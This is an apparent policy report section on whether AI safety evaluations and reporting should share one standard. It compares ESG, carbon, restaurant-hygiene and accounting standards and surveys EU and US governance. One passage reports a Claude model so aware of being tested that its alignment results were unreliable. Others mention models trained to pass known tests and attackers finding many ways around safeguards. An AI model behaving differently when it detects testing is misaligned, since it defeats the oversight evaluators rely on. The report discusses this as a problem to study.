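Suppose a hospital expects to gain $10 million from Tern, the invented model, with a standard deviation of $6 million because Tern sometimes fails badly. It expects $9 million from a rival model, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If *λ* is 0.5, Tern is worth $7 million to the hospital and the rival $8 million, so the hospital buys the rival. If it can't compare the two developers' safety reports, it might assume a standard deviation of $4 million for both. Tern then appears worth $8 million and the rival $7 million, so the hospital buys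 the riskier model.

The hospital considers only its own gains and losses, so it would not count the harm if criminals used Tern to attack a different hospital. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected returns leave out such harms unless someone adds them, and they do not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

### Companies can adopt a standard without saying more

The history of sustainability reporting casts doubt on the first premise. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, a July 2026 article by Hajin Kim on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes a study of more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. Kim and four colleagues used language models to measure how specific and quantitative each report was, how much of it was promotional "fluff", and how much bad news it contained.

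After 2015, far more companies published sustainability reports and adopted voluntary frameworks such as GRI's and SASB's. But the average report became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, even though it had more tables and charts. Although newcomers with thin reports explain part of the decline, reports from companies that had been publishing them since 2015 or earlier also became less specific and less quantitative.

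The researchers also compared companies that had adopted a framework with companies that had not yet adopted one. Companies that adopted GRI's standards used more tables but fewer figures relative to the length of the text. SASB adopters wrote less fluff but also used fewer figures, while TCFD adopters wrote less fluff and disclosed more bad news. Kim found no consistent evidence that adopting a framework improved reports, and warned that adopters may already have differed from other companies.

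Kim's explanation is that outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a report or named a framework, so a company that does neither looks bad. They have a much harder time judging whether a report is candid. An AI developer could likewise adopt a common standard, announce that it had, and publish little of use. Kim proposes firmer agreement on what a good report contains for each topic. This supports making standards more detailed rather than abandoning them. The data also end in the year the ISSB issued its first standards, so the study can't show whether those work better.

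Legal mandates do not guarantee that companies will report either. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) studies a French law that requires companies with more than 500 employees to report their carbon emissions. Only half of the companies covered by the law filed even one report between 2014 and 2021.

Common standards work better when they specify how to measure. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program sets out four methods for measuring carbon dioxide from burning fuel, and larger units must use the more exact ones. AI safety has few such rules. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed AI safety benchmarks and found that only 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

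### Restaurant grades and buyers' choices

Buyers respond to comparable scores if they see them when choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when Yelp, a review site, began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores for restaurants, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another.

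It is less clear that such scores make food safer. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene grades in Los Angeles had cut hospital stays for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, and the finding became a standard example of successful disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result did not hold with better data and methods. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital stays had fallen relative to the rest of California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. That makes a regional cause plausible, especially since the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California.

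Even a single grading scheme can stop distinguishing good from bad. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

### What mandatory disclosure changed

Three studies offer better evidence on the third premise, that disclosure changes behaviour. Each compares companies or sites covered by a new disclosure rule with similar ones that were not, before and after the rule began. If emissions fell by 12 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be about 8 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

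*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studied a British rule that made listed companies report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) studied the US reporting programme. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) studied a mine safety rule under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The mine results in the table come from *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, Chicago Booth's summary of that study.

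| Rule | Comparison group | Estimated effect | Data already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK carbon reporting, from 2013 (Downar and colleagues) | Listed companies in other EU countries | Emissions down about 8%, no significant change in gross margins | Yes, site by site |
| US greenhouse gas reporting, public from 2012 (Tomar) | Canadian facilities, which already disclosed their emissions | Emissions down 7.9% | Mostly not |
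| US mine-safety reporting, under a 2010 law (Chicago Booth) | Mines whose owners did not report to the SEC | Safety citations down about 11%, injuries down 13%, productivity down 0.9% | Yes, on a regulator's website |

The British and mining results suggest that readers benefit when public facts become easier to use. Before 2013, anyone who wanted a British company's total direct emissions in Europe had to add up figures for separate power plants and factories. The mining companies' safety records were also public, but investors reacted more strongly when the records appeared in SEC filings. When a company disclosed them there, mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much after an imminent-danger order, and the median fall in share price after a safety citation was 1.4 percentage points larger.

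However, companies can improve what they report by shifting the problem elsewhere. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) studied the same British rule, which did not cover suppliers' emissions. Companies' reported emissions fell, but their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3 per cent, and the total changed little. Because estimates of suppliers' emissions are unreliable, the researchers also checked listed suppliers' direct emissions. These rose among foreign suppliers but fell among British ones, which also had to report. An AI standard that covered only models on sale could similarly encourage a developer to keep its riskiest models for internal use.

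Tomar's results suggest that rewards from buyers and investors may not be necessary. Facilities seem to have used the published figures to compare themselves with their peers. Those that looked more carbon-intensive than their peers later made larger cuts, and the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 per cent. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. The effect was larger where a state's senators favoured climate action, so companies may have feared new laws.

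AI developers might learn from each other in the same way. If every developer reported how often attackers got past its safeguards on the same test, a developer with an unusually high rate would know it could do better. But AI safety has no physical units. Downar and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases are easier to measure than most sustainability topics because they have such units and an accepted way of adding different gases together.

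Cutting common harms, such as fraud committed with AI, by around 10 per cent would be worthwhile. A similar cut in risk would not be enough for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, where the important decision is whether to release the model at all. Narrow rules may not have even a small effect. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

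### The case for keeping several standards

A standard written too early could keep bad methods in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, calls AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on measuring AI's capabilities and effects as "immature and fragmented". The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that there was no consensus on any biosecurity test at the time.

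A reasonable rule can also become outdated quickly. If a standard had fixed the limit at 10 million tokens per attempt, which the UK institute used for the oldest models it tested, tests would have understated what Mythos Preview could do.

One reply is to update the standard on a schedule, but this is harder than it sounds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers the TOP Guidelines on research transparency as a model of gradual improvement. Those guidelines date from 2015 and received a substantial update in 2025, and ten years would be far too long for AI. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, only one of whom reported updating a benchmark regularly. Another had planned to but lost the incentive because he got little feedback on whether anyone was using it. A common standard could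 help by giving test builders guaranteed users, if someone also paid for the updates.

Developers can also train their models to pass a single well-known test. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to aim for the measure instead of what it was meant to measure. The interviewee who did update his benchmark estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published, because he expected models to learn the questions almost immediately.

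A standard can reduce this problem by fixing the test procedure while letting testers keep the questions secret and replace them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep test material or train on it without the auditor's consent. They also want auditors to plant marked data that would reveal a breach. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, which argues for shared testing, cites Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that has published standardised crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. But secret questions would not solve a problem that crash tests do not face, which is that an AI model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research found a Claude 4.6 model so aware of being tested that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment.

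Assessors who use different methods may catch faults that a single method misses. Suppose three assessors each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in Tern. If their results are independent, at least one will find it 94 per cent of the time. If all three use the same method and miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 60 per cent. The Singapore document cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems, far more than any fixed list of attacks could realistically contain. This is a strong argument against limiting every assessor to the same tests, but a weaker one against a short common set that assessors can supplement with their own.

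Established companies might also shape a standard to suit themselves, for example by choosing tests they already pass or requirements that only they can afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at level 2 about $1 million or more. That is little for a company that spends billions on a model, but it could be a serious burden for a small firm that adapts an existing model for dentists. Limiting the most demanding requirements to the most capable developers would address the cost problem, but established companies could still influence which tests are chosen.

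Finally, a standard that many countries and companies have to accept may settle at the lowest level any of them will tolerate. The usual solution is a common baseline that governments can add to, as some have added double materiality to the ISSB's standards. A low baseline is useful if readers recognise it as a minimum, but harmful if a developer can meet it and advertise its model as safe. Developers should therefore have to use different words for meeting the baseline and for going beyond it. GRI already makes companies distinguish between reporting "in accordance with" its standards and "with reference to" them.

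### Reporting formats, test methods and thresholds

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a "single standard" as one decision. Governments and companies could agree on how to report a test but not how to run it, or on both but not on what result is acceptable.

The case for a common vocabulary and reporting format is already strong. A common format would let readers see whether two results came from the same kind of test, without preventing assessors from trying new methods. The Singapore document says evaluation reports should state the system's version, the test environment, the task, how testers drew out the model's abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions linking the result to a real risk.

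AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in February 2026 that a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU had agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members and the companies they consulted did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open what testers should keep secret, since details of a successful attack could help criminals.

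A template would not be enough if developers could fill it with vague text, as many companies did with sustainability reports. It should therefore require facts that someone can check, preferably machine-readable numbers.

The case for standardising test methods depends on the danger. According to the Singapore document, the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse material is comparatively mature, and the main problems are standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards. Waiting for better science would achieve little there. But the document describes assessing loss of control as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Assessors of that risk need room to try different approaches.

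Hacking tests fall in between. Testers could agree on token limits, numbers of attempts and scoring for a core set of tasks, while building new simulated computer networks as models beat the old ones. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring its answers, both of which affect whether results can be compared. It is meant for outside evaluators and covers agents, which the network plans to address next, in less detail.

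Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics. They argue that rigid standards lead to box-ticking, while loose ones let companies look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. A small core of identical tests, with the rest of the audit left to the auditor, seems a reasonable compromise. Readers could compare the core results, and auditors could still look for problems that nobody had anticipated.

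Common thresholds would be the most valuable of the three for catastrophic risks, but the hardest to agree on. The Singapore document suggests that rival companies and countries could benefit from sharing carefully defined thresholds, but it lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as a subject for further research. A shared threshold also means little unless testers allow the same number of attempts. Even a perfect test could only measure how much a model helps an attacker, so someone would still have to decide how much extra danger the public should accept.

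A wrong threshold could also do more damage if everyone used it. If one developer sets its threshold too high, a stricter rival or an outside assessor can point out the difference, but no one can make that comparison when all developers share the same threshold. But waiting for a perfect threshold leaves each developer to set its own. Governments could reduce both problems by adopting provisional thresholds for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, with an expiry date that forced them to review the evidence.

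### Whether comparability matters to a regulator

Buyers need comparable claims because they can't inspect models themselves. A regulator with legal powers and expert staff could examine each of the few frontier developers directly, using information too sensitive to publish. It could find Larkfield's safeguards inadequate without knowing whether a rival's were worse. Ten audits at Brundage and colleagues' level 2 would cost roughly $10 million or more, which a government could easily afford.

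For the most serious risks, this is a good reason not to wait for a common public standard. But private examination works only if the regulator can act on what it finds. US facilities had to measure their emissions from January 2010 and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency by September 2011, but the agency did not publish the figures until January 2012. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions before publication, although the comparison relies on estimates of the facilities' earlier emissions. The agency was collecting the data to inform possible future rules, not to limit emissions. An AI regulator that could delay a release would have much more influence.

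A regulator would also need some consistency. Without common tests, its staff might approve one developer's model and reject another's equally dangerous one, and the second developer would have good grounds to object. Regulators in different countries might likewise reach different decisions about the same model. They could solve this problem by agreeing on methods, without publishing a score for every developer.

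Direct examination will also become harder as dangerous abilities spread. The Singapore document estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A regulator that can examine five companies closely this year may have to deal with dozens of developers and thousands of modified models once open models catch up with today's frontier. It would then need standard tests that many assessors could run in the same way.

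## What makes competing standards converge

Regulators, buyers and developers could all want shared tests and still end up with several competing sets, because each would prefer the others to switch. Economists have studied this problem mainly in technology, where companies have backed rival railway gauges, modems and video discs.

### Why users gather around one standard

A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, which economists call a *network effect*. The effect can also be indirect, as when people buy the games console with the most games and studios write games for the console most people own. Strong network effects often lead a market to settle on one standard, because each new user of a standard gives others more reason to adopt it.

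Safety reports have a network effect too, because each developer that joins a standard gives readers more pairs of models to compare. If five developers share one standard, readers can compare ten pairs. If three use one standard and two use another, readers can compare only four. But the effect is weaker than for telephones, because Tern, the invented model, works just as well when a rival model has a different certificate. It is also weaker because readers get most of the benefit of comparison, while developers often choose the standard.

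Switching costs discourage users from adopting a common standard. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the example of electrical plugs, which differ even among countries with the same voltage. A common design would help trade, but switching would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets across many countries. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that switching costs and network effects can together lock a whole market into early choices. Most AI assurance schemes are only a few years old, so switching is still fairly cheap, but it will cost more once companies have built contracts and records around a scheme.

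A regulator that controls access to a market can sometimes set the global standard without other countries' agreement. This can happen when producers can't do without that market and want to make one product for the whole world. Many people expected the EU's sustainability directive to work this way before the EU cut it back.

### When both sides want a common standard

Suppose Larkfield, Tern's developer, has built its tests around standard A, and a rival, Ostrey, has built its tests around standard B. Each gains $4 million from using its own standard, because it doesn't have to rebuild its tests. Each also gains $6 million if both use the same standard, because customers stop asking for a second audit. The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars. Its structure comes from a model in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019).

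| | Ostrey uses A | Ostrey uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield uses A | Larkfield 10, Ostrey 6 | Larkfield 4, Ostrey 4 |
| Larkfield uses B | Larkfield 0, Ostrey 0 | Larkfield 6, Ostrey 10 |

Both companies would rather share either standard than use different ones, since even the one that gives way gets 6 instead of 4. But each has a reason to hold out if it expects the other to give way. When neither knows what the other will do, the model has an equilibrium in which each company chooses its own standard with a probability of (4 + 6) / (2 × 6), or five in six. They then adopt the same standard only 28 per cent of the time. Each gets 5 on average, less than the 6 it would have got by conceding at the start.

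The result depends on how much each company values its own standard. If that value were 1 instead of 4, they would choose the same standard almost half the time without talking, and a short conversation would probably be enough for them to agree. If it were 7, each would do better with its own standard whatever the other did, so they would keep separate standards and earn 14 in total, although they would earn 19 with a common one. Larkfield could then pay Ostrey 2 to switch, and both would be better off.

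Some companies do not want a common standard. A developer whose model would come last in a fair comparison may want to prevent that comparison, and could do so by changing its reporting format whenever rivals matched it. Better negotiation would not help, but Simcoe and Watson point out that a court or a major customer can end this kind of cycle by enforcing compatibility.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to make products compatible: companies can compete until one standard wins, negotiate in a standards body, follow a dominant player, or use converters. Crosswalks are a kind of converter. Competition can be slow if cautious buyers wait for a winner, as some did when the rival format DIVX threatened the DVD. Competition can also show that both standards are useful. Bluetooth's designers meant it for home networks, but it lost that market to Wi-Fi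 and now connects headsets and keyboards.

### Who wins in international committees

Negotiation tends to favour countries whose companies are well organised at home, according to Büthe and Mattli. They studied ISO and the IEC, which together produced about 80 per cent of international product standards. Working groups of experts write increasingly specific drafts, and can't reopen a settled issue unless members reject a draft outright. National bodies vote at the end, when most of the content is fixed. A country therefore has the most influence if its companies hear about a proposal early and its delegates all take the same position.

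European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes information to companies and works out a national position. The US has several hundred competing bodies. Many depend on selling their own standards, and they share news of international work only with their members.

Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in five industries in the US and four European countries in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. Most companies in both the US and Europe expected standard setting to become more international. But 93 per cent of the European companies thought standards should be developed first at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the American ones. 83 per cent of European companies typically knew about a draft standard while companies could still change it, compared with less than 70 per cent of American ones.

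In finance the advantage is reversed. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) explains that American institutions are better coordinated there and that American interests usually prevail in international accounting standards. The contrast supports the two researchers' theory, because the US is the same powerful country in both fields.

The survey is old and covered industries such as chemicals and steel, but the origins of two AI standards fit its findings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023) reports that a Canadian committee proposed ISO/IEC 42001. It also describes a German proposal for rules on certifiers, which appears to have become ISO/IEC 42006. The US and China, home to most frontier developers, proposed neither. The theory is less informative about tests of dangerous abilities, which mostly come from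 government institutes and private evaluators outside ISO.

### The accounting merger that stalled

American companies follow accounting rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Most other large markets use international standards (IFRS) from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Paul Pacter, a former IASB member, attributes the spread of IFRS to two decisions by gatekeepers. The world's securities regulators endorsed the standards for cross-border share offerings in 2000, and in 2002 the EU decided to require them for listed companies from 2005.

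In October 2002 the two accounting boards, the IASB and FASB, agreed to make their standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable". If one board had a clearly better rule, the other would adopt it, and if both rules were poor, they would write a new one together. *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (Pacter, Journal of Accountancy, 2013) reported mixed results ten years later. Some rules matched in principle and others only partly, and some projects had failed because the boards could not agree.

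The larger question was whether American companies would switch to IFRS. In 2007 FASB and its parent body told the SEC that investors would be better served if these companies moved to an improved version of IFRS. The SEC's *Commission Statement in Support of Convergence and Global Accounting Standards* (2010) set out a plan that would allow a decision in 2011. But in their final report, published in July 2012, the SEC's staff did not recommend whether, how or when to adopt IFRS, according to Cahill's *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS* (2012).

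American critics had some technical objections. They thought IFRS was less developed for mining and oil, insurance, and industries with regulated prices, according to IAS Plus' *SEC staff report on IFRS*. But control over the standards seems to have mattered more. Ryan writes in *The Muddled State of Accounting Convergence* that the SEC and both boards were willing to compromise, but none seemed ready to give up its right to decide. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said, "I don't feel any pressure at all to go along with anybody," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *The Rise and Stall the U.S. GAAP and IFRS Convergence Movement*.

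This resembles the case in the table where each side values its own standard at 7. The US market is large enough for American companies to raise money under American rules, so the SEC lost little by refusing to switch. It had also made merging the two standards less valuable in 2007, when it stopped requiring foreign companies that used IFRS to restate their profits under US rules. By December 2025 foreign companies listed in the US were worth over $14 trillion, about three quarters of it in companies using IFRS, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). The chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, supported narrowing the remaining differences between the standards.

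Such recognition is less secure than a merger. In 2025 the SEC warned that it might withdraw recognition if the IASB lacked stable funding, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies use of global accounting standards in US*.

The four ESG frameworks that consolidated had little legal power to give up. FASB, whose rules had the backing of American law, kept its own standards, and the EU has done the same with its sustainability standards. AI schemes may therefore be easier to merge now than after legislators write particular ones into law, although an early merger could make poor tests hard to replace.

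### The ESG conditions applied to AI

The ESG record suggests five conditions that help standards converge. Accounting is a useful check on them because it met most of the conditions, yet convergence still stalled.

| Condition | ESG standards for investors | US and international accounting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant user group | Large asset managers | Investors | None |
| A regulator that controls market access | Many, acting together through IOSCO | The SEC, which kept its own rules | Several, with different rules |
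| A trusted host body | The IFRS Foundation | The same foundation | Only for parts of the work |
| Existing drafts to merge | Yes | Two complete sets of rules | For management and reporting, but few for danger thresholds |
| Stable things to measure | Emissions, but few social topics | Mostly, in units of money | Few |

AI safety standards may struggle to converge mainly because their users don't all want the same information. The asset managers who pushed for common ESG standards all wanted to know about financial risk. A hospital that buys Tern wants to know whether Tern will make mistakes with patients, while a security agency wants to know whether Tern could attack a power grid. Each might support a common standard for its own purpose, which would produce several standards.

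Regulators have some leverage because developers sell much the same models in many countries. A strict rule in one large market could spread, but a developer could also keep its riskiest features out of that market.

ISO can host standards for managing a company, and the international network of AI institutes has begun to agree on testing practice, but neither yet covers everything a frontier audit would need. A host also needs money. Hohl described funding problems at the IFRS Foundation and at the bodies that oversee international auditing standards, which rely on the accounting profession. An AI standards host funded by developers would depend on the companies whose models are assessed against its standards.

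Stable measures are also scarce. Hacking tests have no fixed unit like a tonne of gas, and they may stop distinguishing between the best models within months.

These conditions do not guarantee convergence, as the accounting case shows. Some may not be necessary either, because the list comes from a single partial success.

### What makes AI easier or harder

A frontier standard might need the agreement of only about ten developers, whereas thousands of companies had to change their sustainability reports. Fewer developers could hold out, although each holdout would matter more. Developers also share assessors. If METR used the same reporting template and had similar access at each company, some safety claims would be easier to compare even without a formal agreement.

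Slow standard-setting is a greater problem for AI safety than it was for ESG. Canada's standards body was publicising the project behind ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. The UK institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, that length will double almost eight times during another three-year standards project. The committee could settle how to report a test, but its choice of tasks would be out of date.

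Secrecy also limits who can help develop common tests. A committee with dozens of national members can't safely circulate detailed material for testing whether a model helps build biological weapons. Common tests for the worst dangers will probably come from small groups of governments that already share secrets, so other countries would have to take the results on trust.

Rival governments may not agree on what counts as safe. According to *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), the US, the EU, China, Russia and India all have policies that require or encourage AI assurance, but China puts more emphasis on social stability and political alignment. A model that evaded questions about a banned subject might pass a Chinese assessment and fail an honesty test elsewhere. The dispute over materiality was similar, but the parties were not also competing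 for military advantage.

The small number of developers and their use of the same assessors should help most with agreeing on reporting formats and test settings, because this requires sharing little secret information. Secrecy and rivalry are the main obstacles to common thresholds, which would affect whether a company or country could release its best model.

### What the comparison can predict

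The comparison with ESG and accounting standards is more useful for predicting the order of convergence than its timing. ESG standards bodies that wrote for the same readers merged while the dispute over materiality continued, and the accounting boards aligned some rules without agreeing on who should be in charge. AI standards will probably converge first on reporting formats, then on settings for a few common tests, and last on thresholds. Schemes with legal force in large markets will probably continue to coexist, perhaps with some mutual recognition of results.

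Neither history can show whether the winning standard would be good. Farrell and Simcoe note that economists still disagree about whether markets tend to choose the better technology, partly because natural experiments are hard to find.

A serious AI accident could speed up convergence by giving one regulator or group of users much more influence, but it could also produce more standards. The *Exxon Valdez* spill prompted the first of six ESG frameworks, and the ISSB did not issue its first standards until 34 years after the spill.

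## Governments that could impose a common AI standard

A government can settle which of several rival standards applies in its market by requiring developers to meet one of them before they sell there. To do this well, it needs the power to block an unsafe model and staff who can judge the technical work. For the standard to spread, developers or other governments also have to follow it. The table applies these three tests to the main candidates.

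| Public body | Can it block a model? | Can it judge the technical work? | Do others follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | Partly, with help from standards bodies and outside experts | Some developers do |
| US federal government | Informally, and bills would add legal powers | Yes, through its testing centre | Probably, since most leading developers are American |
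| California | No, but it can seek fines | To a limited extent | Yes, other American lawmakers copy it |
| China | Yes, for services offered to its public | Yes, mainly for content | Rarely outside China |
| Australia | Only in its own market, if it legislates | Partly, through a new institute | Unlikely to lead alone |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes | Yes, other testers use its software |
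| International network of AI institutes | No | Yes | Its members do, voluntarily |

No body passes all three tests today. A government's power over a model also depends on where the developer is based. It can restrict the training and internal use of a model built on its own territory, but it can usually only keep a foreign model off its market.

### The EU's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that explain how to meet these duties. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume a company meets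 the duties the standard covers unless the regulators can show otherwise.

Suppose Larkfield sells a tool that ranks job applicants using its model Tern. The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Larkfield could ignore the harmonised standard, but it would then have to show in some other way that the tool was accurate enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard for legal safety, so it could become the common standard even though it is voluntary.

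A system can receive the presumption without an outside check, because the Act lets companies assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including hiring. Some biometric systems normally need an outside assessor, but a company that applies the harmonised standards in full can assess them itself.

The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and their first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The EU responded by postponing the rules for high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendment also moved the date for AI in products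 that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028.

The European drafters are writing their own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the EU AI Act governs particular systems and the ISO standard doesn't. But a company that sells worldwide may need to meet both standards.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI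 signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find another way to show that they meet them.

The safety chapter requires every developer that signs to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk and decides which would be unacceptable. It tests the model and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the results and its reasoning. It also has to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone suitable.

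The code therefore standardises which risks developers track more than how they measure them. A developer can no longer leave out hacking, but each still defines its own tiers, so tier 2 at one company may not match tier 2 at another. The code seems to influence what developers write, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks.

From August 2026, the Act empowers the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, a developer can keep a model out of Europe, and the EU can do much less about a model that a company uses only inside its own American offices.

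### The White House accord

The US government has started with a pledge. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out:

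1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

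The accord originally had no dates either. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list. Both are Elon Musk's companies.

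| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The dates are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to judge its controls against. Those standards are also internal to each company, so six companies could produce six sets of criteria. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

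Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose an assessor that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work.

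Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Desai's objection is still correct, because the accord's wording allows either an auditor or an evaluator. But fixing this with a definition taken from accountancy might exclude METR because of its staff's social ties, and admit a large firm that has never tested a frontier model. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. A workable rule could require teams to have both kinds of expertise and to publish their ties to the developer.

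### The federal testing centre

The US government tests AI models through CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that examined Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. CAISI can judge technical work, but Congress has not written it into law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre in its present form, and a later secretary could reorganise or close it. An earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, would have put CAISI into statute and had it license private auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk.

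Making CAISI's tests compulsory would not be enough on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A testing agency with a fixed deadline could easily fall behind, since models can beat a test soon after it is ready, as they did with the UK institute's Zero Energy test.

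### Three bills in Congress

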